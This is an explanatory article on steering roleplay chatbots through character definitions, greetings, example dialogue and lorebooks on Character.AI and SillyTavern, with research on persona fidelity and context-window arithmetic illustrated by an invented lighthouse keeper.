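# Steering Roleplay Chatbots with Character Definitions, Example Dialogues and Short Persona Prompts

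## How a language model is given a character

A roleplay chatbot is a program that answers its user in the voice of a particular character, such as a detective, a dead poet or a flatmate. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Most people who make characters write a character definition, which is text describing the character the model is to play, and do not train the model or write code. Often they add a greeting (the character's opening message) and some example dialogue to show how the character speaks. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a popular site for making and sharing characters, has over 20 million active users and 18 million chatbots.

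### One long text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

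*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic method for getting a conversation out of a language model. The designer writes a preamble that sets the scene, as in a play script, and follows it with some sample dialogue. The user's text then alternates with the model's. If the model has learned its training text well, the most plausible continuation is the sort of thing that someone who fits the preamble and talks as in the sample would say. On this account, the model plays a part by continuing the script and needs no separate faculty for it.

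Shanahan and his co-authors had in mind base models, which have been trained only on raw text. Developers now train chat models much further, but the underlying mechanism is the same. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, states that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens. The difference is that its developers have trained it on text divided into messages, each marked with one of three roles. "User" marks what the person typed, "assistant" marks what the model produced, and "system" marks directives on how the model should act. The text under the "system" marker is the system prompt, where a character definition usually goes. In the guide's example, a one-sentence system prompt asks for the style of a pirate, and the model answers a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting with "none, me hearties".

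A chat model also has a character before an author gives it one. In the later stage of training, developers use curated conversations and human feedback to teach the model to answer as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. An author's character has to displace this default, called the assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models and concluded that training ties them only loosely to the assistant persona, which suggests that it may be easy to displace. They also found that the displacement can be partial. When given a role that resembles an assistant, such as a lawyer, the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as language models.

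### Three ways to write a lighthouse keeper

Take an invented character, Agnes Tull, who keeps the light on Corran Rock. Her author can state what she is like:

> Agnes Tull, 61, has kept the light on Corran Rock for thirty years. She is impatient, dry and proud of her lamp, and she prefers ships to visitors.

The author can give instructions instead:

> Answer in one or two short sentences. Do not apologise or offer help. When a visitor lingers, mention the tide.

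Or the author can show her talking:

> When a visitor asks if she gets lonely, Agnes says, "Forty ships went past last night. Wipe your feet." When another asks how the lamp works, she says, "It turns. If it stops, you'll hear about it."

Stated traits leave the model to decide how a character behaves. "Impatient" fits a woman who interrupts, one who sighs and one who leaves the room. Instructions are much easier to check, since anyone can count sentences, but they cover only what the author foresaw. A character built from these three alone would be curt but otherwise generic. SillyTavern's *Prompts*, part of the manual for a chat program popular with roleplay hobbyists, advises that models follow a request to do something more easily than a request to avoid it. If that is right, "Do not apologise" is the weakest of the three instructions.

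Sample lines work through in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Shanahan and colleagues call this the ability to "carry on in the same vein". SillyTavern's manual recommends sample lines to authors because showing is often easier than explaining. That seems right for a voice like Agnes's, since describing the rudeness of "Wipe your feet" would take a long paragraph. But nothing in the lines marks which of their features matter, whether the brevity, the ships or the order to the visitor at the end. A model may also infer a broader personality from them than the author intended.

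Most authors combine all three. Below is a complete request for Agnes, in the order the model receives it. The main instruction is adapted from SillyTavern's default. Software joins the parts into one continuous text and marks the role at the start of each message.

| Part | Role | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | System | Write Agnes Tull's next reply in a fictional chat between Agnes Tull and a visitor. |
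| Traits | System | Agnes Tull, 61, has kept the light on Corran Rock for thirty years. She is impatient, dry and proud of her lamp, and she prefers ships to visitors. |
| Instructions | System | Answer in one or two short sentences. Do not apologise or offer help. When a visitor lingers, mention the tide. |
| Example dialogue | System | When a visitor asks if she gets lonely, Agnes says: "Forty ships went past last night. Wipe your feet." When one asks how the lamp works, she says: "It turns. If it stops, you'll hear about it." |
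| Greeting | Assistant | Door sticks. Push. |
| Conversation so far | User, then assistant | "Sorry to turn up unannounced. Could I see the lamp?", then "Up the stairs. Don't touch the glass." |
| New message | User | Were you ever frightened out here? |
| Opening of the reply | Assistant | Only the marker that opens the assistant's turn |

Whatever the model produces after that last marker is Agnes's answer. Hugging Face warns that without the marker, a model may carry on writing the visitor's message.

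The next request contains all of this again, plus the answer and the visitor's next message, because the model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, tells them to send the full history every time. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between messages, so the developer doesn't have to resend it.) The same guide notes that earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. This lets the author write the greeting, which the model continues from as though it were its own first line. An author can add example dialogue the same way, as earlier messages that were never actually exchanged.

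The definition therefore competes with the conversation. SillyTavern's manual describes the message history as a style guide for word choice and writing style, and warns that rewriting the main instruction has limited effect once a history exists. Shanahan and colleagues had already made the more general point that the opening description is necessarily brief, and that the conversation extends or overwrites it, sometimes without the user meaning to. If Agnes gives two long, gracious answers and the visitor lets them stand, long, gracious answers become part of the pattern the model continues.

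### Why the text stays short

A character definition has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account for one reply. The system prompt, every message and the reply all count towards it. This limit now matters little for a single character. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists sizes from 200,000 to a million tokens depending on the model. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, and Agnes's definition takes about 150. However, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, which Anthropic calls context rot, so a longer definition can make replies worse even when it fits. Some chat applications also make room in a long conversation by discarding the oldest text first, which can include the character's definition unless the application protects it.

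The second reason is money. If a definition is 1,000 tokens long, each user message 50 and each reply 150, the request has grown to 20,850 tokens by the hundredth message, and the definition makes up less than 5% of it. The hundred requests together come to about 1.1 million input tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a price, as of December 2026, of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the input for this conversation costs $4.38. Resending the definition accounts for only 40 cents of that.

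Caching removes most of this cost. If a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, Anthropic's servers reuse the earlier processing and charge 20 cents per million tokens for the repeated part. The input for the same hundred messages then costs about 32 cents, provided that the user never pauses for much longer than four or five minutes. The discount starts only at 512 tokens, so it would not apply to Agnes until she and her visitor had talked for a while. A longer definition therefore costs little for one user. A company that pays for millions of conversations has more reason to care about the length, and some platforms do limit it. Kieserman and colleagues describe Character.AI's creation form, which limits the length of the text in its fields.

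### Measuring whether the character holds

Persona fidelity is how closely a model's replies match the character it was given. Persona drift is a decline in fidelity over a conversation, so measuring it requires measuring fidelity at least twice. (Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for a model moving away from its default assistant persona, which is close to the opposite problem for a roleplay author.) Researchers quantify fidelity in four main ways, and each can give misleading results.

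The most direct way to judge whether a model stays faithful to its character is to ask people. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) studies models that play clients for trainee counsellors. Its rating scale for character consistency has a useful middle grade for answers that fit the character but that the person would probably have phrased differently. "I'm afraid the lamp room is closed today" would earn Agnes that grade. However, people disagree, at least when the question is loose. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of annotators scored 12 dialogues with simulated patients for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their agreement was 0.131, −0.134 and −0.040 respectively, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and values around 0 mean practically none. Twelve dialogues is a very small sample, and none of these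 criteria directly measures fidelity to a character. More specific questions seem to help a great deal. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play people with varying degrees of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and five psychologists scored 20 of the resulting narratives on a clinical scale. Their agreement reached 0.92, but this approach requires several expert raters.

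Researchers often have a second model rate the replies because it is cheaper. Lu and colleagues, for instance, had one sort replies into those fully in the role, partly in it (the model still calls itself an AI) and not in it at all. Such a judge may be bad at recognising characters. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models two-turn dialogues from novels, scripts and video transcripts and asked which of four or five candidates was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while human participants were right 90.8% of the time. The exact gap deserves little weight, because Zhou and colleagues had first removed every case that was easy for another strong model, and they tested no model newer than 2025.

 

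Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that model judges can share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. They therefore compared their three model judges with the psychologists, and agreement between the two sets of average scores on those 20 narratives was 0.95. A model judge can evidently work well on a narrow task, but someone has to check it on that task first.

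Researchers can also question the character directly, using a questionnaire. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) describes two common formats. In one, the model picks options on a personality scale. In the other, it answers open questions and another model scores the answers. Repeating the questions measures drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) ask about a character's concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compute drift as 1 − cos(A₀, Aₜ), where A₀ is the vector for the first answer and Aₜ is the vector for the answer at turn t. Drift is 0 when the two vectors point the same way.

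However, what a model reports about its character can differ widely from how it plays it. In *Stable Personas*, the models' self-reports for the strong ADHD persona rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale between the 6th and 18th turns, while judges' ratings of their behaviour fell by 3.5. The problem also occurs without assigned characters. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' agreement with statements about themselves poorly predicted their choices in scenarios built from those statements.

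Counting features of the text requires neither a judge nor a self-report. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules and word lists to count features such as questions, hedges, polite phrases and words in capitals, so the same transcript always yields the same figures. For Agnes, one would count apologies and sentences per reply. But a model can reach the right count in a way no person would. Konnelly and colleagues found models that met their politeness target by repeating "Thank you so much!" and their hesitation target by putting "um" at the start of a sentence. *Back in Style* also compares spelling and word patterns to measure how well personas can be told apart. This measure rose with the length of the conversation (a correlation of 0.79 across five customer-service systems), so a talkative partner can make a persona look more distinct than it is.

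## The creation form on Character.AI

So far, Agnes Tull's author could write the definition in any order and at any length. On Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, she would type it into a form with five text fields, and the company's software would build the request sent to the model. New chatbots on the site are public by default, so any user could find Agnes and talk to her.

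Kieserman and colleagues recorded the form in 2025 while collecting the text of 5.8 million chatbots from the site. The limits below are in text characters (letters, spaces and punctuation marks), and the token figures assume four text characters per token. The last column shows how Agnes's author might fill in each field.

| Field | Limit | Tokens (rough) | Agnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | 5 | Agnes Tull |
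| Tagline | 50 | 12 | Keeper of the Corran Rock light |
| Description | 500 | 125 | The two sentences on her age, her work and her temper |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | 1,000 | Door sticks. Push. |
| Definition | 32,000 | 8,000 | Her three instructions (short answers, no apologies, mention the tide) and her two sample lines |

The tagline is there mainly to help users find a chatbot, and the description holds a few sentences about the character. Only the definition, which holds about 6,000 words, has room for long instructions and many sample lines. The hint inside the empty definition field reads, "What's your Character's backstory? How do you want it to talk or act?" The form is designed for one character per chatbot, but Kieserman and colleagues found many creators who had put a whole family or school class into one.

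The limits have changed at least once. In April 2025 users petitioned Character.AI to raise its 2,048-character limit on greetings to 2,500 or 3,000 (*Raise the Greeting Limit on Character.AI*). Kieserman and colleagues recorded a limit of 4,096, double the old one. The petition had only four supporters, so the company probably had other reasons for the increase. In July 2025 Character.AI began to let creators write more than one greeting for the same chatbot. Bishop (2026), in *Character.ai Launches New Tools to Empower AI Content Creators*, reported a new guide for creators and a redesigned process for making characters on phones, but no new limits.

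It is unclear how long the form will last. On 12 October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. The site was still running then, but the company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

### Ninety chatbots and one question

Before analysing what creators had written, Kieserman and colleagues checked whether text in the form's tagline, description, greeting and definition fields reaches the model. A tagline, for instance, could be used only for the site's search page. They made 40 copies of one chatbot and put the sentence "I'm 21 years old" in a single field of each, with ten copies for each field. Then they asked every copy, "How old are you?" Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the text in all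 four fields reaches the model.

That conclusion seems sound, although their appendix describes no copies without an age, and 21 is a fairly likely guess for a roleplay character. Each field produced at least nine right answers out of ten, which a model that guessed 21 half the time would match only about once in a hundred attempts. Ten trials are too few, however, to show that a field always works. If the model used a field's text only three times in four, it would still get ten out of ten about one time in eighteen.

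Kieserman and colleagues then made 50 more copies with contradictory ages, such as 21 in one field and 61 in another. They paired the greeting with the description, the definition or the tagline, and also tested it in combinations of three and four fields. In some combinations the chatbots tended to give the age from one particular field, but the researchers found no consistent order of priority. The more contradictory ages a chatbot had, the more likely it was to give an age that appeared in none of its fields.

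The lack of a clear order is less surprising if the fields end up in one long text, where no rule makes a definition take priority over a tagline. Kieserman and colleagues do not explain the invented ages. Perhaps the competing numbers weaken one another, and the model gives an age typical of such a character instead. Every combination they tested included the greeting, so we can't tell from their results whether a definition would override a description that contradicts it.

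Some creators repeat facts on purpose. In *Character AI Bot Master Document* (2025), an anonymous creator recommends overlapping sections because "bots need repetition and reminders to stay consistent". That advice is compatible with the age test as long as the copies agree, but later edits can make them conflict. If Agnes's author changes her age to 62 in the description but forgets to change it from 61 in the greeting, the mismatch recreates the second half of the experiment.

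In the first half, the researchers asked directly for an age, which has one right answer that the model can copy word for word. That is weak evidence that a personality typed into any field will take hold. Impatience has no single answer to copy, and Agnes has to show it without being asked about it. She has to sound impatient, to the right degree, while talking about lamp oil or the weather, and still sound that way in her fortieth reply. Asking her whether she is impatient would tell us little, because a model's self-report is a poor guide to its behaviour.

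The test helps narrow down the cause of a fault. If Agnes turns out gracious and talkative, her author can be fairly confident that the description reached the model, and can look for the problem in its wording or in the rest of the prompt.

The fields may differ in how much they affect a character's manner, even though they have no consistent order of priority for ages. The greeting is the only field that always takes the form of a message from the character, so it may well influence style more than a description does, even if it has no more influence on facts. An author could test this by giving one chatbot a curt greeting and a definition full of gushing sample lines, giving another the reverse, and counting the words in their replies.

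The results may also be out of date. According to *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), a company blog announcement, new chats have started on the PipSqueak 3 model since late September 2026. The company describes it as noticeably smarter than PipSqueak 2 and better at keeping track of a chat. It may handle contradictions differently from the 2025 models.

### When the greeting is nearly everything

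Most creators leave most of the form empty. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million chatbots between July 2024 and January 2025. They started with the creators featured on the home page, moved on to the users those creators followed, and randomly sampled up to five chatbots from each user. Only 33% of the chatbots had a description and only 4% had a definition, so at least 63% had neither, which leaves the name, the tagline and the greeting.

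The 4% figure is probably too low. The form has a checkbox that keeps a definition private, and a program that reads public pages cannot collect private definitions. Lee and Joseph do not mention this setting when they describe their data collection. If their program recorded hidden definitions as empty, 4% is the share of chatbots with a visible definition, and the share with any definition could be much higher. Creators who put the most work into a definition may be the most likely to hide it. The figure for descriptions does not have this problem, because the checkbox hides only the definition.

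The sample has other limitations. Taking at most five chatbots per user gives less weight to prolific creators, who may use more of the form. Lee and Joseph also had to discard nearly all of the 193,570 chatbots whose greetings were so long that a bug kept the program from reading other fields. They counted chatbots rather than conversations, and half of the chatbots they collected had 373 interactions or fewer, so the few that people talk to most could look quite different. These limitations are unlikely to overturn the finding that a typical chatbot on the site has no description.

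When a chatbot has only a name, a tagline and a greeting, the greeting is the main steering text. The model has to infer from that one message who is speaking, where the scene takes place, how the character talks and who the user is supposed to be. "Door sticks. Push." is a good greeting for Agnes if a description and a definition support it. Without them, the model has only her name, a tagline and three words about a door, and might well portray her as a friendly old lighthouse keeper who offers tea.

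If the greeting had to carry Agnes alone, her author would need something more like this:

> *The lamp-room door opens an inch. A woman of about sixty looks at your shoes before she looks at you.* "Thirty years on this rock and they still send visitors at spring tide. Agnes. I keep the light. Wipe your feet, and don't touch the glass."

This takes about 240 of the 4,096 characters. It gives her age, her job and her opinion of visitors, and it also works as a sample line, with narration in italics and speech in short sentences. The *Bot Master Document* advises creators to match the greeting's style to their example dialogue and to establish a place, a time and a situation in the greeting. Without example dialogue, the greeting is the model's only evidence of style before the user types.

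A greeting is limited because it shows only one moment. Agnes is short with this visitor, but the greeting doesn't show whether she is always like that or has had a bad morning. A one-sentence description could make that clear. As the conversation moves away from the door and the tide, it resembles the opening scene less and less, and a character defined only by a greeting seems especially prone to persona drift.

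A famous name can make up for a short greeting. Lee and Joseph linked roughly one chatbot in four to a particular fandom, such as a game, a television series or a band, and describe that as a conservative estimate. The model's training data often includes a lot of text about such characters, so the name alone brings in a history and a way of talking. A greeting that is long enough for Albert Einstein can therefore be far too short for an invented character like Agnes, whose name brings in no such background.

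Greetings also give the user a part to play. Lee and Joseph found that greetings often portray the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other people in the scene. Kieserman and colleagues quote one chatbot text that reads, "you're his personal maid". When a greeting sets up a relationship, the model has to maintain it as well as the character. Agnes's greeting casts the user as an unwelcome visitor, which suits her, but an author who wants her to treat an inspector differently from a tourist would have to specify that outside the greeting.

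Creators can also tick a box so that each new chat opens with an AI-generated variation on the greeting they wrote. This adds some variety at little risk when the chatbot has a full definition. But if the chatbot depends on its greeting, the user may start from a paraphrase of the only sample of the character's voice. For example, if the model changes "Wipe your feet" to "Please come in, but mind the floor", Agnes becomes more polite than her creator wrote her.

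### Does the model read past 3,200?

Creators who fill in the definition often hear that most of it is wasted. RoboRhythms, a blog with advice for Character.AI users, states that the site processes only the first 3,200 characters. If that is true, the last nine tenths of the field has no effect, and neither do sample lines that a creator puts at the end of a long definition.

Creators believe that the definition field accepts more text than the model reads, but the evidence for this is poor. RoboRhythms' *How to Write a Character AI Definition Template That Holds* gives 3,200 characters as the size of the field itself, while Kieserman and colleagues and Lee and Joseph both give 32,000. The two numbers differ by a single zero, so a copying mistake could account for some of the confusion, but it would not explain the creators' belief.

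The *Bot Master Document* takes a middle position. It tells creators to dismiss the "hard 3200 character limit", because a bot does pick up instructions and sample lines beyond that point, "just not reliably". But its writer had tested these methods only on established fictional characters, and says that the model's knowledge of the source material helps. If a bot based on a famous series of novels knows a fact that appears 5,000 characters into its definition, the model may have learned that fact from the novels. The document also recommends placing example dialogue last, after eight other sections, which is the worst place for it in a long definition if the limit is in fact hard.

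A search found no statement from Character.AI confirming or denying the limit, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The age test cannot settle it either, because it was about which field held a fact, not how far into the field the fact appeared.

It is plausible that Character.AI trims some definitions. Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计* (a Chinese translation of a company post on prompt design), describes software that builds each prompt from a template, the available data and a token limit. Text that exceeds the limit has to be cut, but the cutoff could vary with the length of the conversation or the model in use. What creators have noticed may also have another cause. Models generally recall less from longer texts, so they could miss a fact deep in a long definition even if the site sends every word.

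Anyone with an account could test the claim in an afternoon, using a fact that the model cannot guess, such as that Agnes once had a dog named Halyard. The tester makes three copies of Agnes with the same 6,000 characters of background that doesn't mention a dog. The first copy has an added line about Halyard near the beginning of the definition, the second has it after the 4,000th character, and the third doesn't have it. The fact appears in no other field, and every chat uses the same model. The tester then opens 20 new chats with each copy and asks, "What was your dog called?"

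If the site discards everything after 3,200 characters, the copy with the late line should do no better than the copy without it. If the model reads the late text less reliably, as the *Bot Master Document* predicts, Halyard should appear in some of the chats. If position makes no difference, the early and late copies should do about equally well.

A clear failure at 4,000 characters would not establish the exact limit. The author could put the line about the dog just before the 3,200th character, then just after it, and check whether the bot mentions the dog only in the first case. The cut-off might vary with the kind of text, since software usually counts tokens, and unusual names take more tokens than ordinary prose. Repeating the question at the end of a long conversation would show whether less of the definition is used as the chat grows.

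Recalling a dog's name tests only one fact. It matters more to an author whether sample lines placed late in the field affect how the character speaks. The same design can measure this if the lines include an odd habit, such as calling every visitor "inspector". The author then talks to each copy about the weather and counts how often the word appears.

Until somebody publishes such a test, it makes sense to put the essential traits and the best sample lines first, which does no harm if the claim is false. The first 3,200 characters hold about 600 words, roughly five times the length of Agnes's whole definition, including her traits and sample lines. Space is a problem mainly for creators who write histories, lists of relatives and several versions of the same facts. RoboRhythms also complains about popular chatbots that waste 800 to 1,000 characters on lists of adjectives such as "kind,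 loyal, brave". Adding more adjectives would not help much anywhere in the field.

### What other people add

The completed form supplies only part of what the model receives. According to Groeneveld, a prompt at Character.AI may also include the user's attributes, messages the user has pinned as memories, the type of chat, any experiments the company is running and the whole conversation so far. The company has since added to these inputs. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026) reported in April that an improved memory system had arrived and that Lorebook, a tool for describing a fictional world, was on its way. TopTut's *Character.AI Review 2026* (2026) lists Lorebook as introduced.

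The list also includes the user's persona, a short text in which users describe who they are in the story. It acts as a second character definition, written by someone who may never have seen the first. If a user's persona is Agnes's long-lost daughter, the model has to reconcile that with a definition in which Agnes prefers ships to visitors, and the creator can't control how. The age test gives some reason to expect problems when the two texts contradict each other, although Kieserman and colleagues did not test personas.

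The conversation itself affects the character more gradually. A character written to run a word game may drop the game and follow the user to another subject. The *Bot Master Document* warns that clipped, ungrammatical messages from the user bring similar replies, and recommends mentioning the place and the current situation often. Two people who start with the same chatbot and the same greeting can therefore be talking to noticeably different characters half an hour later.

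Users also choose the model, which Character.AI calls a "chat style". ShortSqueak, one of the styles released in September 2026, gives quick, short replies, while PipSqueak 3 is for general roleplay. Agnes might seem perfectly in character on ShortSqueak even if her instruction to answer in one or two sentences had no effect. Her author would have to try her on both styles before crediting the definition with her short replies.

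Star ratings are the slowest influence on a character. Users can rate individual replies, and the feedback gradually shifts how the character responds. The *Bot Master Document* treats rating as training and sets out a routine. The creator holds a first conversation of at least 25 messages, generates three to five alternatives for each reply, combines the best lines into an edited version, and rates it four stars. One star is only for replies that are badly out of character or make no sense. This advice rests on one creator's experience, with no comparison between rated and unrated copies, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the stars. The edited replies also stay in the conversation as examples, which alone could improve later replies.

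If ratings work as the document describes, strangers can retrain a chatbot once it is published. The document's writer keeps every bot private or unlisted for that reason, and because other people's messages would bring in their own tone.

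## Character cards in SillyTavern

People install SillyTavern on their own computer or phone. It assembles the text of each request and sends it to whichever model they have connected, which may be a commercial model such as Claude or an open one running on the same machine. Users can then read the whole request, which SillyTavern recommends as a way to understand why a reply came out as it did. By contrast, Kieserman and colleagues had to build 40 chatbots to find out whether the text in four of Character.AI's fields reaches the model.

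Users load characters into SillyTavern as character cards. A card is usually a PNG portrait with the character's text stored in the image file as structured data, as christophera's *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification* describes. Anyone who saves the image has the whole character, including the parts that Character.AI would let a creator hide. The model never receives the portrait, but in *pixi's practical modern botmaking*, the experienced card maker pixi calls it the main reason people download a card.

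### The six original fields

The first version of the card format had six fields. Agnes Tull's author might fill them in like this:

| Field | Purpose | Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Labels the character's messages | Agnes Tull |
| Description | Holds everything the model should know about her | Her age, work and temper, and her three instructions |
| Personality | Sums her up in a few words | Impatient, dry, proud of her lamp |
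| Scenario | Gives the circumstances of the conversation | A visitor has come to see the lamp. The tide covers the causeway at dusk. |
| First message | Opens the chat (the greeting) | Door sticks. Push. |
| Example dialogue | Shows how she speaks | Her two sample lines, each in its own block |

SillyTavern's *Character Design* tells authors to put all the important facts in the description and to keep the personality field brief. In the finished request, the two fields are ordinary text a few lines apart, so a trait probably has much the same effect in either. pixi's recipe for a simple card uses only a name, a description, a greeting and a portrait.

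A short character name saves tokens because SillyTavern puts the name at the start of every message from the character. "Agnes Tull" takes about three tokens and "Agnes Tull, Keeper of Corran Rock" about eight. Over a hundred of her replies, the longer name uses about 500 extra tokens, more than three times the length of her whole definition.

*Character Design* also recommends a long first message, because it makes the character less likely to give very short answers later. This is sensible for most characters, but Agnes's author wants very short answers and so should keep "Door sticks. Push." as the first message.

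In the example field, the author types a start marker before each exchange, which divides the examples into blocks. SillyTavern replaces the marker with a separator, or with a line introducing a new example chat, before the text reaches the model. When space runs out, SillyTavern removes the examples one block at a time, so if Agnes's two lines share a block, they disappear together.

### What versions 2 and 3 added

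Version 2 character cards, described in Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025), let authors write instructions to the model as well as facts about the character. A card's system prompt replaces the user's main instruction in the program, though the author can include a placeholder that inserts the user's version. Its post-history instructions go after the conversation, close to where the reply begins. Alternate greetings give the user several opening scenes to choose from.

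pixi would move Agnes's "Answer in one or two short sentences" out of her description, on the principle that each field should do its own job and writing instructions belong in the system prompt. There is a catch. SillyTavern's *User Settings* lists two switches that decide whether a card's system prompt and post-history instructions take precedence over the user's own. With the first one off, the instruction never reaches the model, and Agnes may become talkative for no reason visible on the card. An author who shares cards with strangers might reasonably leave the essential instructions in the description, untidy as that is.

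The largest addition was the lorebook, a collection of short texts that the program inserts only when the conversation calls for them. Version 2 let authors embed one in the card, where it goes by the name "character book". (motioneffector's *Character Cards*, the documentation of a code library for reading cards, lists it among the version 3 additions, but SillyCard, a tool maker's blog, places it in version 2.)

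Agnes's author could write an entry for her dog, with the keywords "dog" and "Halyard" and this text:

> Halyard was Agnes's dog, a black collie who slept in the lamp room. He died twelve years ago. She changes the subject if anyone asks.

When a visitor asks, "Did you ever keep a dog?", SillyTavern finds the keyword "dog" in the recent messages and adds the matching lorebook entry to that request. Once the recent messages no longer mention dogs, SillyTavern leaves the entry out, and it stops using tokens. SillyTavern never includes the keywords in the request, so the entry's text has to name the dog. *World Info*, the SillyTavern manual's page on lorebooks, therefore tells authors to make each entry complete on its own.

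Keyword matching can miss a subject when the visitor doesn't use any of its keywords. If the visitor asks, "Any company out here besides the gulls?", no keyword matches, so the request doesn't mention the dog, and the model may say Agnes has a cat. More keywords help a little. SillyTavern can also compare the meaning of recent messages with the meaning of each entry, but *World Info* warns that nobody can then predict exactly which entries will be included, and recommends keywords for predictable results.

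One entry can activate another. If Halyard's entry says he came ashore from the wreck of the *Maren*, and the wreck has its own entry, a question about the dog brings in both. An author can also give an entry a probability, or make it "sticky" so that it stays active for a set number of messages after its keyword appears. All active entries share a token budget. SillyTavern inserts entries marked as permanent first, then the rest from the highest order number down, until the budget runs out.

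Version 3 added decorators, which are short commands the author types in the entry itself, above its text, to set conditions for inserting it. kwaroran's *Lorebook* explains 14 of them in plain words. One inserts the entry only after a given number of messages, another inserts it only at a set interval of messages, and another blocks it if a certain word is present. The author can also set how close to the end of the conversation the text goes.

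This lets a character change as the conversation goes on, which a fixed description cannot do. When a visitor asks Agnes whether she was ever frightened on the rock, her author may want her to brush off the question at first and tell the true story only after they have talked for a while. To do that, the author could write an entry about the night the lamp failed, give it the keyword "frightened", and set it to wait until the twentieth message. motioneffector's *Lorebooks & Decorators* shows the same command in use. According to SillyCard, programs differ in how they import these settings, so an author should test the card in each program where people will use it.

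### The order of a request

SillyTavern joins all these pieces into one text. The table gives a typical order, compiled from SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager*, for chat models, and *Context Template*, for models that take one unbroken text.

| Order | Text | What happens when the window fills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main instruction, or the card's system prompt | Stays |
| 2 | Lorebook entries set to come before the character | Stay within their own budget |
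| 3 | The user's persona | Stays |
| 4 | Description, personality and scenario | Stay |
| 5 | Lorebook entries set to come after the character | Stay within their own budget |
| 6 | Example dialogue | Goes first, one block at a time |
| 7 | Greeting and conversation | Goes next, oldest message first |
| 8 | Post-history instructions | Stay |

Users can rearrange most of this. With a chat model, they can drag the parts into a new order or switch any of them off. With a text-completion model, they edit a template, and any field missing from the template is not sent to the model. If Agnes seems unaware of the tide, the template may have left out her scenario, which the user can check by reading the finished request.

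*Character Design* calls the name, description, personality and scenario permanent tokens, because SillyTavern sends them with every request. A card's system prompt and post-history instructions are also sent every time if the user allows them, so an author should count them too. But the greeting enters the conversation only once, as its first message, and stays only until the program needs the room.

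### Which text goes first

By default SillyTavern gives the conversation priority over the example dialogue. How soon the examples start to disappear is a matter of arithmetic. Let W be the context window, P the permanent tokens, E the examples, R the space reserved for the reply and m the average length of a message. The number of messages that fit alongside all the examples is

n = (W − P − E − R) / m, rounded down.

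If a card has 1,000 permanent tokens and 600 tokens of examples, and 300 tokens are reserved for the reply, a 4,096-token window leaves 4,096 − 1,000 − 600 − 300 = 2,196 tokens for the conversation. At 150 tokens per message, that is enough for 14 messages, including the greeting and the user's newest message. This calculation ignores the few dozen tokens of the main instruction.

If the examples are three 200-token blocks, SillyTavern drops the first at the 15th message, the second at the 16th and the last at the 18th. At the 19th it starts removing the conversation itself, beginning with the greeting, so within five messages the prompt has lost every line that the character's author wrote to show how it speaks.

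By then the conversation contains eight or nine replies in the character's voice, which serve as samples in place of the originals. Losing the originals hardly matters if those replies are good, but if Agnes has already started to offer tea, the lines that might have corrected her disappear when they are needed.

The user can set SillyTavern to keep the examples permanently. In this case, that leaves room for four fewer messages, so the program drops the greeting at the 15th message instead of the 19th. That seems worthwhile for a character whose appeal lies in her voice. But the user controls this setting, so an author who wants to be certain the sample lines stay has to put them in the description.

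The same card behaves very differently in other windows:

| Context window (tokens) | Messages that fit with all the examples | Messages that fit once the examples are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 14 | 18 |
| 32,768 | 205 | 209 |
| 256,000 | 1,694 | 1,698 |

The window size in the top row is much of the reason older guides recommend short definitions. *Character Design* gives 2,048 tokens as the limit of the first LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023 and many hobbyists ran at home. It warns that a 1,000-token definition in such a window halves the model's memory, and SillyTavern turns a card's token counter red when the definition takes up more than half the window. The window size in the bottom row is ordinary today. SillyTavern's *Chat Completions* mentions a service with windows of up to 256,000 tokens, and some of Anthropic's models accept a million.

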